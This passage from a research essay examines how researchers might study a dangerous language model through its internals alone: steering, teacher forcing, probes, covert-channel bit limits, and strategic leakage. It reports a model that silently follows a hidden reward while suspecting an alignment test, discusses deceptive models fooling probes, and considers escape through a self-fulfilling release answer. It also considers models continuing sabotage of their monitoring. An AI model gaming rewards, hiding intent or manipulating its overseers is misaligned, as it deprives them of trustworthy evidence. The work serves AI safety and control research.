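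Probes and sparse autoencoders also train on exported internals, but they are small networks that start from scratch and can't act on a preference. Decoders made from copies of the studied model call for more caution. LatentQA and the warm start for NLAs use text that another model wrote, so neither trains a decoder to imitate the studied model's text. An NLA's reconstructor learns to reproduce the studied model's activations, which is closer to subliminal learning, but it can't produce text. None of these experiments tests whether a trait can pass into a decoder through this kind of training.

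A decoder's text could also end up in training data. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal paraphrase texts, and they filtered the paraphrases strictly for accuracy. Training a student model on them raised its preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference rose even when the texts contradicted it. If an NLA's verbaliser is a copy of a dangerous model, its explanations might similarly pass some of that model's traits to a later model trained on them. Labels from an unrelated model would be more likely to pass on the labelling model's traits.

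## Can a finding be checked without sampling text?

Labels, probes and decoded explanations show what an activation correlates with. A feature may be active whenever a text mentions rabbits even if the model never uses it to predict a word. To find out whether the model uses a feature, researchers have to change it and see whether the rest of the computation changes as they predicted. They usually look for that change in text the model writes, but an internals-only study can't sample text.

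### Features that a model barely uses

A feature can look important but have little effect. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". For each of 16 names, a small sparse autoencoder trained on activations at the last word had at least one feature that was strongly active when that name was the right answer and only weakly active when it was the giver's name. Most researchers would label such a feature "Mary is the recipient" without testing it further.

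Munigety then removed the features one at a time (ablation) and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Removing a feature lowered this difference by 0.67 on average in sentences where its name was the answer, and hardly at all in others, so the labels correctly identified which name each feature affected. But the difference started at about 3.7, so the odds of the right name over the wrong one only fell from roughly 40 to 1 to 21 to 1. With fifteen of these features removed together, the model was still right on 98% of the sentences, so GPT-2 evidently has other ways of getting to the name.

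The features that best distinguished the two roles tended to have less effect when removed (a correlation of −0.56, though over only ten features). When Munigety reworded the sentences, the features stayed nearly as active, but removing them had less than half the original effect, a drop that couldn't be seen from the activations alone.

None of these measurements needed sampling, because each sentence has one correct next word. Most questions about a dangerous model don't have a single correct word to check against.

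### Steering a rhyme

For more open-ended questions, the usual test is steering, and *AutoLexSteer* (2026) is a typical example. The model gets the beginning of a sentence, and a program adds a vector that should make it use a target word. The model then writes the rest, and GPT-4o scores the result. The test also includes sentences on unrelated subjects, which the vector should not affect.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering to check what their natural language autoencoder (NLA) wrote about a poem. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned rabbits, as if the model had chosen its rhyme before starting the second line. They tested this in four steps:

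1. They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout.
2. The NLA's reconstructor R turned the original and the edited text back into activations, and they took the difference, Δ = R(edited) − R(original).
3. They added this difference to the model's activation h at the line break and nowhere else, with a strength α: h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖
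4. They sampled the second line.

One of the new lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines became incoherent, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction instead of adding a difference, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. Perhaps the plan in Opus 4.6 is mostly at another layer or is spread over several tokens.

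The result is fairly good evidence that the explanation described something the model uses. But the edited explanation contained the word "mouse" many times, so the vector may have made "mouse" more likely regardless of what the model was planning.

### Turning a reward into a penalty

The second experiment deals with that possibility. The user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt (the standing instructions given before the conversation) contains a line of code that rewards even numbers. The model always gives an odd number without the code, but with it almost always gives an even one, such as 42, and never mentions the reward. The NLA's explanations did mention the reward, along with a suspicion that this was an alignment test.

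Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked the token that closes the reward code, where the explanations referred to the reward most clearly. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in five explanations of that token, averaged the resulting vectors and added the average at that token only. They repeated the procedure ten times with new explanations. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and it always gave a number.

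The edit didn't specify which number to choose, so the model had to get from "even numbers bring a penalty" to an odd answer. This is better evidence than the rhyme was that the explanation captured something the model reasons with. But the setup is brittle. Changing the size of the reward changes how often the model gives even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

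This experiment hardly needs sampling in the first place. If each number is a single token, one forward pass gives the exact probability of an odd answer:

P(odd) = p(1) + p(3) + … + p(99)

Sampling can only estimate this figure. If some numbers take two tokens, researchers can put each of the fifty odd numbers into a fixed input as the answer and score it. The main danger is a reply that doesn't begin with its answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which a program reading only the first token would record as answer A. Researchers can fix this by writing the opening words of the reply for the model.

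### The rhyme test on fixed text

A line of verse has more tokens, but researchers can write the lines themselves and measure the probability the model assigns to them. They append an ending to the prompt, run the model once and add up the log-probabilities of the ending's tokens. This sum is the total loss on the ending with its sign reversed. In this method, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the text researchers supplied, rather than from tokens it generated. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) contrasts teacher forcing with ordinary generation.

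Suppose someone writes "And off he went, a very happy rabbit" and the same line with "mouse". The numbers below are invented to show how the test would work:

| Invented log-probabilities | "…rabbit" | "…mouse" | Mouse minus rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −21 | −26 | −5 |
| Steering from "rabbit" to "mouse" | −24 | −23 | +1 |
| Random vector of the same length | −22 | −27 | −5 |

The lines share every word but the last, so the shared words cancel in the final column. Before steering, "rabbit" is about 150 times (e⁵) as likely as "mouse". Afterwards, "mouse" is nearly three times as likely as "rabbit". The random vector makes both lines less likely without favouring either, so a general disturbance can't explain the change. To test whether the steering vector simply makes "mouse" more likely in any text, researchers could add it at a line break in an unrelated text that continues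 with "mouse". If the word's likelihood rises by as much there, the vector probably has little to do with planning a rhyme.

In the original experiment, the steering vector came from an explanation that the verbaliser had sampled. But people could write both descriptions themselves, one of a couplet about to end in "rabbit" and one of a couplet about to end in "mouse", and pass them to the reconstructor, which can't write text. Or they could take the average activations on two sets of human-written couplets and subtract one from the other. Either way, they should list the inputs and steering strengths beforehand.

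Researchers also have to choose a layer without watching what the model writes. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a logit-lens measurement that takes one forward pass predicted which layer to steer at, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.92. It also predicted which concepts could be steered at all, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 over five models. The measurement depends on how strongly a direction favours a target token, so it suits a concept like "mouse" better than one like an intention to wait.

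### Do fixed endings predict what a model writes?

Scoring prepared text is an established way to evaluate steering, and it sometimes shows more than a sample does. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards short-sighted choices and had it complete a sentence about taking a car now or a better one in a year. The model wrote "latter", choosing to wait, so the sample alone suggested that the steering had failed. But "latter" and "immediate" had the same probability, 0.39, so another sample could easily have gone the other way. Before steering, "immediate" hadn't been among the top ten tokens.

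The main test used 50 open-ended prompts per behaviour. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote one continuation that showed the behaviour and one that didn't, and the test compared their probabilities with and without steering. Several steering vectors turned out weaker than earlier work had reported. The vector for short-sightedness made far-sighted continuations less likely, as intended, but it also made short-sighted ones slightly less likely. The difference between the two would have looked like a success on its own, which is a good reason to report both columns of a table like the one above, and not only the last.

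The format of the fixed text matters too. Pres and colleagues steered the model to accept changes to its programming and asked whether it would authorise a more formal tone. Given the options (A) yes and (B) no, it chose yes. Without the options, it wrote that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation. A study that measured only the logits of "A" and "B" would have reported that the steering worked.

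*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, by Haseeb and Tahir (2026), makes a more direct comparison possible, because it measured the same models both ways. They trained three copies of a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations. Each copy then also gave misaligned replies on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The fixed-text measure is the average log-probability per token of a prepared misaligned reply minus that of a prepared aligned one. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of a few attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention step, with the output of the same heads in the original model. These are the results on the same nine prompts:

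| Training data | Misaligned replies when sampled | After replacing five heads | Preference on fixed replies | After replacing three heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | −0.009 | −0.066 |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 0.013 | −0.107 |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | −0.022 | −0.122 |

The test on fixed replies showed the direction of the change and its order across the models, but not its size. The preference for misaligned replies fell in all three models, most for finance and least for medical, and sampled misalignment fell in the same order. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the fixed-reply test replaced only the three heads that all the models had in common. Nobody could have predicted from a fall of 0.12 that the share of misaligned replies would drop from half to an eighth. Before the replacement, the preferences were all close to zero, which might have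 suggested that the models had no particular leaning. Haseeb and Tahir warn that the measure "does not directly estimate generated misalignment".

The prepared replies also came from the medical model itself. An internals-only study would have to use replies written by people or another model, and the agreement might be worse.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied steering on 36 sets of two-choice questions and found that vectors that work on average can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on individual prompts. A study that uses only one couplet could hit such a prompt and reach the wrong conclusion, so researchers should prepare dozens. Braun also found that steering is less reliable when the differences between the paired examples used to build the vector point in inconsistent directions, which can be checked without sampling.

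### Patching, ablation and probes

Steering tests whether adding something to an activation has an effect. Activation patching can show where in the network the effect comes from. Researchers score it with a difference in logits M, such as "Rome" minus "Paris":

share recovered = (M after patching − M on the second text) / (M on the first text − M on the second text)

Here researchers copy an activation from the run on the first text into the run on the second. A score of 1 means the copied activation was enough by itself to restore the first text's answer. In the sentences about Mary and John, Munigety found that one of the model's 144 attention heads scored 1.02 by itself, and that another scored −0.54, which means it shifted the answer towards the wrong name. The method suits an internals-only study very well, but it needs two texts that differ in only one way and a pair of answers to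 compare.

Ablation needs neither if researchers score it by the loss on fixed text. They remove a feature, run the model on human-written passages and see where its predictions get worse:

effect = loss with the feature removed − loss with the feature in place

For example, removing a feature for Russian should raise the loss on Russian text but not on English text. The loss covers every token of a passage, so nobody has to guess which word the feature affects. A small effect is hard to interpret, because it might mean that the model doesn't use the feature or, as with the fifteen name features, that something else can do the same job.

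Researchers can test a probe on new inputs without changing anything inside the model. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) trained probes on simple data and tested them in more realistic situations where Llama-3.3-70B replied deceptively. The probes responded far less to ordinary replies unrelated to deception. An internals-only study could copy this design, but people would have to write the deceptive replies. That would test whether a probe detects deception in a text, which isn't quite the same as detecting that the model is deceiving someone.

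In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI suggests a method that doesn't require the model to write anything. A researcher asks the model whether it answered everything as a fully informed user would expect, fills in "yes" as its answer, and checks whether a lie detector classifies that answer as a lie. FAR.AI considers it an open question whether lie detection works on answers the model didn't choose.

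One reason for doubt is that models can sometimes tell when they didn't write the text in their own turn. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into a model's turn that argued against its usual preference on harmless questions, such as whether it prefers indie games or blockbusters. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 afterwards, it recognised the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the method, and never disowned text it had written. They switched off written reasoning for this question to measure what the model could recognise in a single pass. A probe for lying might therefore respond to the model's recognition that it didn't write the text, rather than to lying.

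Writing the honest and dishonest answers in the same style would remove only part of the problem. Wang and colleagues found that models detect insertions mainly by their mismatched style. But in three of the four models that could detect insertions better than chance, text that contradicted the model's preference was also easier to detect, and a lie is likely to contradict it.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

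All of these tests compare only options that somebody thought of in advance. A list with only "rabbit" and "mouse" would miss "house", which was as common as "mouse" when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the couplet. "House" was easy to foresee because they had put the word into the edit. The list would also miss the lines that became incoherent, so the numbers for "rabbit" and "mouse" alone would make the steering look cleaner than it was.

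Some behaviour would be very hard to foresee. One example is what Anthropic's researchers call answer thrashing, in which Opus 4.6 works through a problem and gets 24 each time, but repeatedly answers 48. Once people know about this, they can write such a passage and measure the probability of 48 at the end, but it is hard to imagine anyone putting it on a list of behaviours to check beforehand.

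Long plans pose a different problem because any single wording of one is very improbable. Even if a model gives each token of a 100-token plan a probability of one half, which is a high estimate, the whole plan has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. A harmless plan of that length would score about the same, so the figure is uninformative by itself. Researchers need the total probability of every wording of the plan, but there are far too many wordings to run. They can compare two similarly worded plans, but this only shows which of the two is more probable. Teacher forcing also supplies the researcher's next token regardless of what the model would have chosen. If the model would have departed from the plan at the fifth word, the test records a low probability for that token, then scores the rest as if the model had chosen it.

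The same thing happens on a larger scale with agents, whose later actions depend on what they did earlier. A researcher could write an action history in which an AI has already switched off its monitoring, then measure the probability the model assigns to the next harmful command. That tests whether the model would continue the sabotage, but not whether it would have switched off the monitoring in the first place. The model also may not accept the history as its own. Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 transcripts in which earlier turns showed misaligned actions, and it attributed them to someone else 88% of the time. They had no genuine transcripts of Opus 4.5 misbehaving to compare, so some of those answers may reflect an unwillingness to admit to bad behaviour. In either case, a model that declines to continue somebody else's sabotage might still continue its own.

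### Whether anyone would believe the result

A finding that survives these tests may still not persuade the people who decide what to do with the model. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that strong action would need evidence that rests at some point on behaviour many people can understand. For example, a deception probe might respond more strongly when researchers offer the model a fake chance to escape, or a decoder might produce what looks like malicious reasoning. According to the essay, a company probably wouldn't do something costly, such as withdrawing the model, because of either result, even if the method had excellent theoretical and experimental support.

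The essay gives internals a supporting role. They can lead researchers to an input that makes the model do something plainly bad, help explain bad behaviour that has already occurred, trigger a commitment the company made in advance, or change how the company's own staff handle the model. An internals-only study can fully achieve only the last two. The first requires someone to run the input and see what the model does. Even then, Redwood Research warns against searching too hard, because enough optimisation might make almost any model look misaligned.

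The best reply seems to be Francesca Gomez's, in the comments. Doctors sometimes treat patients who show no outward symptoms because of a pattern in an electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. They trust the pattern because they have seen often enough what follows it. If researchers established a similarly strong link between a deception probe and visible misbehaviour in today's models, people might act on the probe's signal alone in a more capable model. Gomez is only mildly optimistic that such a link exists, and adds that decision makers who don't want to find misalignment could dismiss internal signals more easily than behaviour.

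This suits internals-only study, since researchers could establish the link on models they are free to sample from. The weak point is assuming that the link also holds in the dangerous model. Doctors apply what they learned from people to other people, and can usually find out later whether they were right. The dangerous model may be a different kind of system from the models already studied, and researchers who never let it act can't check their conclusions this way. The analogy with medicine is much more convincing for a new version of a familiar model than for the first model of its kind.

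Fixed text can also provide something close to behavioural evidence. Suppose a researcher writes the command that would switch off a monitoring program, places it in the model's turn, and finds that every token was the model's top prediction. Greedy decoding would then have produced exactly that command, so the test shows what the model would have done without letting it act. A manager with no interest in probes could understand this result. The test only works for actions short and standard enough that a person can guess the wording, and someone could still object that the researcher had to think of the action first.

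## How much information reaches the researchers?

The test with the monitoring command gives a yes or a no, while an NLA can write a page of prose about a single activation. The page has more room for a message, but it is less obvious how much more, or how a list of tokens or twenty passages from a corpus would compare. Information theory provides a common unit for comparing them, the bit. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely beforehand.

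### A program that leaks through its bill

Computer scientists have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can use someone else's program without it leaking the customer's data to the program's owner. Suppose a company uses another firm's program to process its payroll. The operating system can block messages and shared files, but the program's owner still has to receive a bill. A charge of $101.37 instead of $101.36 could reveal something about the payroll. Lampson estimated that strict rules about the form of bills would reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take much more.

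The bill is an official channel, but Lampson also described covert channels, which nobody intended for communication. For example, a program can alternate between heavy and light computing, and another program on the same machine can detect the pattern from changes in its own speed. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list all such channels in even a moderately complex system.

In an internals-only study, the studied model is like the untrusted program, and the activations, logits and probe results are like the bill. The researchers themselves receive the results, usually with no accomplice waiting for a signal, so the danger is what the results lead the researchers to do.

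Two of Lampson's rules apply well here. A confined program must have no memory from one call to the next, and a model with frozen weights has none between passes. The customer should also calculate the bill, so that the program can only accept or refuse it. Scoring prepared endings is similar, because researchers write the endings and the model can only rate some as more likely than others. Where such measures are too demanding, Lampson suggested the easier step of limiting how much information the channel can carry.

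### Counting the possible results

The most that a channel can carry is its capacity. For a single use of a channel, Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, define it as

capacity = max [H(sent) − H(sent | received)]

Here H is uncertainty in bits, H(sent | received) is the uncertainty about the message that remains after it arrives, and the maximum is over every way the sender could choose messages. If a result can take at most N forms, the capacity is at most log₂ N bits. For example, a result with eight possible forms carries at most three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify its form.

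This ceiling holds regardless of the model's intelligence or goals, but only if the researchers count every possible result. A program meant to report yes or no has three possible results if it can also crash, so its ceiling is 1.58 bits.

The ceilings below assume that the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, that researchers fixed the inputs and the corpus in advance, and that nothing else about the result can vary:

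| Result | Possible forms | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no from a probe | 2 | 1 |
| One token | 100,000 | 16.6 |
| A ranked list of 30 tokens | about 100,000³⁰ | 498 |
| Twenty passages out of a billion, in no particular order | about 4 × 10¹⁶¹ | 537 |
| An explanation of 500 tokens | 100,000⁵⁰⁰ | 8,300 |
| An activation of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 65,536 |

If their order mattered, the twenty passages could convey at most 20 × log₂(10⁹), or 598 bits. Ignoring the order removes log₂(20!), or 61 bits.

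The table omits full logits because their raw size overstates how much information they carry. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and sixteen bits per score, the logits at one position take up 1.6 million bits. But the model computes them all from the final activation, using an output matrix W that the lab already has. Each final activation produces only one set of logits, so the ceiling is again 65,536 bits. Someone who didn't know W could also learn about W from the logits, so the ceiling would be higher for them.

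*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) shows that the logits can vary in no more independent directions than the activation has numbers. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues use this limit to work back from token probabilities to the activation. With slightly more probabilities than the activation has numbers, they can usually recover the activation up to an unknown linear transformation. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that around 4,600 probabilities would give the same information as all 100,277.

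### What processing can and can't add

Further processing can't raise these limits on how much information reaches the researchers. A ten-page memo about one yes-or-no probe result still contains at most one bit from the model. This rule, the data processing inequality, applies to random quantities, but a lab has one particular model. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves a version for individual objects, in which deterministic processing can add no more than a constant amount of information.

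The rule assumes that the processing adds no other information from the studied model, which isn't true of an NLA whose verbaliser is a copy of that model. Suppose researchers sample a hundred explanations of one activation, which together can hold at most 830,000 bits. If an unrelated model writes them, they can contain at most the activation's 65,536 bits from the studied model. That limit doesn't apply if a copy writes them, because the copy's weights also hold information about the studied model. The verbaliser that named the Oxford study may have been drawing on its own weights.

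### A week of research

These figures add up quickly over a series of experiments. Imagine a small team that has made an exception to the ban on sampling for NLAs and reads the following in one week:

| What the team reads | Ceiling for each, in bits | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 200 yes-or-no probe results | 1 | 200 |
| Top passages for 40 features | 537 | 21,480 |
| 100 ranked lists of 30 tokens | 498 | 49,800 |
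| 30 explanations of 500 tokens | 8,300 | 249,000 |
| **Whole week** | | **320,480** |

The explanations account for more than three quarters of the total. A stricter team might instead write down 50 yes-or-no questions in advance and use probes to answer them. That team would receive at most 50 bits, about as much information as three tokens. The first team's maximum is over 6,000 times higher, or about 1,400 times higher without the explanations.

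The table includes only information that people read. The activations from a single layer on a 1,000-token article come to 65 million bits, but a program saves nearly all of them to disk without anyone reading them.

Writing the 50 questions in advance prevents the model's answers from determining where the researchers look next. A count of bits doesn't measure this protection, because the ceiling is the same without it. If the team instead chose each question by a set rule after seeing the previous answer, there would still be only 2⁵⁰ possible series of answers.

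It is hard to say whether 320,000 bits a week is a lot. In *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which the US Defense Department wrote for secure computers, rates above 100 bits per second are classed as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. Rates under 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings, though administrators should be able to audit channels that may exceed one bit in ten seconds. The first team's reading, which includes thirty pages of prose from a suspect model, averages 0.53 bits per second over the week. By this standard it would be acceptable in most settings but worth auditing.

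Rates of this kind are useful for judging whether a spy could copy large files, but Moskowitz and Kang show that they are a poor guide to the risk from short messages. In their example, the first bit takes one unit of time to send, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. An analyst who looked only at capacity would consider this channel harmless because its long-run rate is zero, but it can deliver a four-bit message without error in 15 units of time. They propose also judging a channel by how long a message it can deliver, how quickly and how accurately. The *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly separates systems that a small, fixed amount of information can compromise from those that only a fast, continuous leak can. The decision whether to release a model seems to be a clear case of the first kind.

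### Most of the bits mean nothing to a reader

Strictly speaking, the researchers had all of this information before the week began. The lab has the inputs and the model's weights, which total 128 billion bits (8 billion parameters at 16 bits each). Every activation can be calculated from these, so by the data processing inequality the study adds no information.

Researchers do learn something from such a study. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same puzzle with AlphaZero, which became superhuman at board games using only the rules and a learning algorithm. Both are short to write down, so by classical measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing. The paper proposes measuring information relative to an observer with limited computing power, who can't work out everything that follows from what they have.

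An earlier proposal makes this precise for predictions. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, consider an observer who can use only some set V of prediction methods, and define the usable information in X about Y as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the smallest average error the observer can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the smallest after seeing it. Their example is an encrypted message. It contains everything in the original text, yet it helps an ordinary reader hardly at all. Decrypting it adds nothing to the classical quantity but a great deal to the usable one.

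A person can't read an activation directly. An NLA's explanation can hold about an eighth as much information as the activation can, but a person can read all of it, so it would be a mistake to rank methods only by how much information they can hold.

Even for readable text, the ceiling of 8,300 bits for a 500-token explanation is too high, because most strings of 500 tokens are gibberish. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) adjusted a single input vector for each text until a frozen model could reproduce the text from it. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a book. The vector supplied only about 4,900 bits, or roughly three bits per token, because the model could predict much of the prose by itself. As a rough estimate, a 500-token explanation would carry about 1,500 bits at that rate.

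The 4,900 bits are also only 7% of the 65,536 bits that 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers could hold, even though the researchers had optimised the vector to hold as much text as possible. Activations from the middle of a model may behave differently, since nobody has optimised them to store text and a decoder may read them in another way. But in practice, anyone trying to extract information from an activation vector would probably get far less than 65,536 bits.

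Much of what is in an activation also comes from the input. Using only the probabilities for the first token of a reply, Nazir and colleagues recovered 24% of a set of hidden prompts to Llama 2 Chat word for word. Researchers in an internals-only study choose the inputs themselves, so they learn nothing new from this part of the activation.

The remaining bits could still contain a code that readers don't notice. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists how much a model can hide in ordinary language as an open problem. According to the agenda, cryptographically strong hiding usually takes much deeper computation than one pass through a language model allows. That is somewhat reassuring about a single pass, but less so about a verbaliser that samples hundreds of tokens.

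### One bit can decide a release

Most bits in an activation affect no one, but a single bit can have a large effect if people have agreed to act on it. For example, when a lab plans to release a model unless a deception probe flags it, the decision depends on one bit.

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) develops this point by supposing that the program and its owner in Lampson's example can both reason strategically. An ordinary program that can leak a few bits has no basis for choosing one piece of the customer's data over another. A strategic program can work out which fact would do the most damage, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, and use the bill to leak only that. The program and its owner needn't use any bits to agree on the fact if it is the obvious choice for both. The harm may then be the worst possible, even though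 the leak is no larger.

Schroeder de Witt doesn't dispute the limits on information. The claim is that they also limit harm only if at least one of three things is true:

- The sender isn't strategic.
- The sender and receiver don't share enough knowledge to settle on a harmful fact.
- The channel's remaining capacity is smaller than the uncertainty about the most harmful fact.

Schroeder de Witt largely accepts the objection that this is only data compression, with shared knowledge as the codebook, but thinks the danger comes from the sender choosing which information to keep based on its consequences. Schroeder de Witt also grants that ordinary limits work well when harm is spread over many bits. For example, a thief who needs a million complete customer records gets little from a ten-bit channel.

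The argument was written for a program with an accomplice, which an internals-only study usually lacks. But researchers can supply the shared knowledge themselves by announcing that a quiet probe means release. A low capacity doesn't help either. If there is a 95% chance that the lab will release the model, the uncertainty about the decision is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

so one yes-or-no result has more than enough capacity to settle it. The lab is left relying on the model not being strategic about this probe within a single pass. That may well be true of present models, but counting bits can't establish it.

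An AI reader from the same family as the studied model comes closer to the original setting because the two models share so much knowledge. Schroeder de Witt cites evidence that language models often settle on the same obvious choice without communicating, and that some can develop simple hidden codes. But the note has no experiment of its own, and the studies of hidden codes it cites involve models that write text, so they don't show that a model could do this through its activations.

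Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about single bits. They assume an arbitrarily intelligent AI that wants to escape, and still consider it safe to let it answer one yes-or-no question, because neither answer is likely to free it. The two conclusions differ mostly because they assume different kinds of question. Armstrong and O'Rourke's view is plausible for a question such as whether a certain drug binds to a certain protein, but a model asked whether it is safe to release could escape by answering "yes". They themselves consider questions with potentially self-fulfilling answers the worst ones to ask.

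They also warn that answers that are safe individually may not be safe together. If five bits is the longest message that people are sure is harmless, two AIs that each give five bits could still produce a dangerous ten-bit message. They propose checking and rewarding each answer before asking for the next. Researchers running an internals-only study with 50 probe results usually can't do this, because nobody knows the right answers. The same weights also produce all 50 results, so the results could form a single message without any communication between passes.

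Schroeder de Witt concludes that designers should limit what a message can lead to, as well as its size. For example, a lab could let a probe's warning block a release but never count the absence of a warning as a reason to go ahead.

### Limiting what the model knows instead

The opposite approach is to restrict the information going into an AI, as in the proposals by Gurkenglas and davidad to keep a system ignorant of our world. In control theory, each bit a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's disorder by at most one bit more than it could have done blind. If manipulating someone requires at least K bits about the outside world, an AI should be unable to do it reliably as long as

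what it knew at the start + what it has taken in since < K

The limit has to cover everything the AI could go on to read, because a few bits can give access to much more information. For example, a short password can unlock a long document, but it is useful only to someone who has access to that document.

An internals-only study gives the model fairly little new information. A 1,000-token passage supplies at most 16,600 bits, and the model retains nothing for the next pass. A passage about the Colosseum, for example, needn't reveal that anyone is studying the model. Researchers can avoid revealing this by leaving out texts that describe their project.

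The main problem is the model's initial knowledge, because training has filled its weights with information about people. Researchers would have to start limiting that knowledge before training, so they can't do this for a model that already exists. Nobody knows how large K is either. A model might need a lot of information to tailor a message to a particular researcher, but a general habit of looking harmless might require almost no information about the study.

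### When a safe channel is too narrow

*Boxed AI*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, treats this as an old problem. It says the central difficulty of confining an AI is finding a channel through which the AI can't manipulate the people in charge but can still provide something important enough to matter. Its example is a system that reports only whether particular theorems, chosen in advance, have proofs from the standard axioms of set theory. People could conceivably build such a system safely, but according to the article, there is no known way to save the world using only its reports.

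Adding noise doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a program has a 25% chance of flipping each probe result before anyone sees it. Each result then carries at most 0.19 bits, and the 50 results together carry at most 9.4 bits. But the noise affects accurate findings as much as misleading ones, so it hinders the researchers as much as it would a scheming model.

Moskowitz and Kang describe the same drawback in a shared database, where an update goes through only if all 15 users approve it. A spy among them can send signals by refusing updates, and the system can obscure these signals by making every user sometimes refuse at random. If each user refuses 10% of the time, an honest update takes about five attempts on average, and at 30% it takes about 211. They want designers to avoid "a secure brick", meaning a system that is secure but unusable.

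In an internals-only study, usefulness and safety conflict most for the results people care about most. A result is useful only if someone would act differently because of it, which would also make it worth manipulating. Fifty answers about how a model represents grammar would be quite safe, but they wouldn't help anyone decide whether to release the model.

Arbital's theorem reports are a partial exception, because a simple program can check a proof without trusting whoever found it. Some findings from a model's internals can be checked in a similar way. For example, NLA explanations helped Anthropic's team find faulty training examples that caused the replies in the wrong language, and people could read those examples themselves. For findings like these, it may be acceptable to let a lot of information through, since a misleading explanation would mostly waste the researchers' time. A report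 that a model has no hidden goal takes only one bit, but no such check exists for it.

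## Could the model shape what researchers conclude?

No program can check a report that a model has no hidden goal, and such a report could be wrong for three different reasons. Researchers may misread a concept that people don't have. Training or repeated inspections may leave a lab with a model that appears safe when examined with the lab's tools, whether or not it is. Or the model may arrange its activations to mislead whoever reads them. Only the third involves intent, and it has the least evidence, so the first two deserve at least as much attention.

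### Concepts without a name

According to evhub, Olah expected very simple models to be easy to understand and somewhat larger ones to be harder, because they lack the capacity to form the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. He expected still larger models to become easier again as their concepts sharpen. His evidence came from image classifiers, where the more capable InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected this trend to stop around human level, as models began using concepts that are still crisp but "quite alien". evhub thought models might not become harder to interpret at that point if the people studying them had enough help from AI.

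A researcher can mistake an alien concept for a familiar one. Suppose a feature is active wherever one party knows something that another is about to find out. Its top examples might include a surprise party, a sealed bid, a chess trap and a fraud. A researcher whose corpus is full of court reports would label it "fraud", and one with a corpus of novels might label it "surprise". Each label would fit the examples that researcher saw but lead to wrong predictions on other text.

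Nobody knows how common such concepts are in present models, but these models already use information that doesn't show up as words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the same passage after two different questions. When the question was about when the events took place, "past" appeared in the J-lens as the model read. When they asked only for the next word, "past" never appeared, although the model still got the tense right. Someone searching the J-lens for "past" in the second case would have wrongly concluded that the model was ignoring tense.

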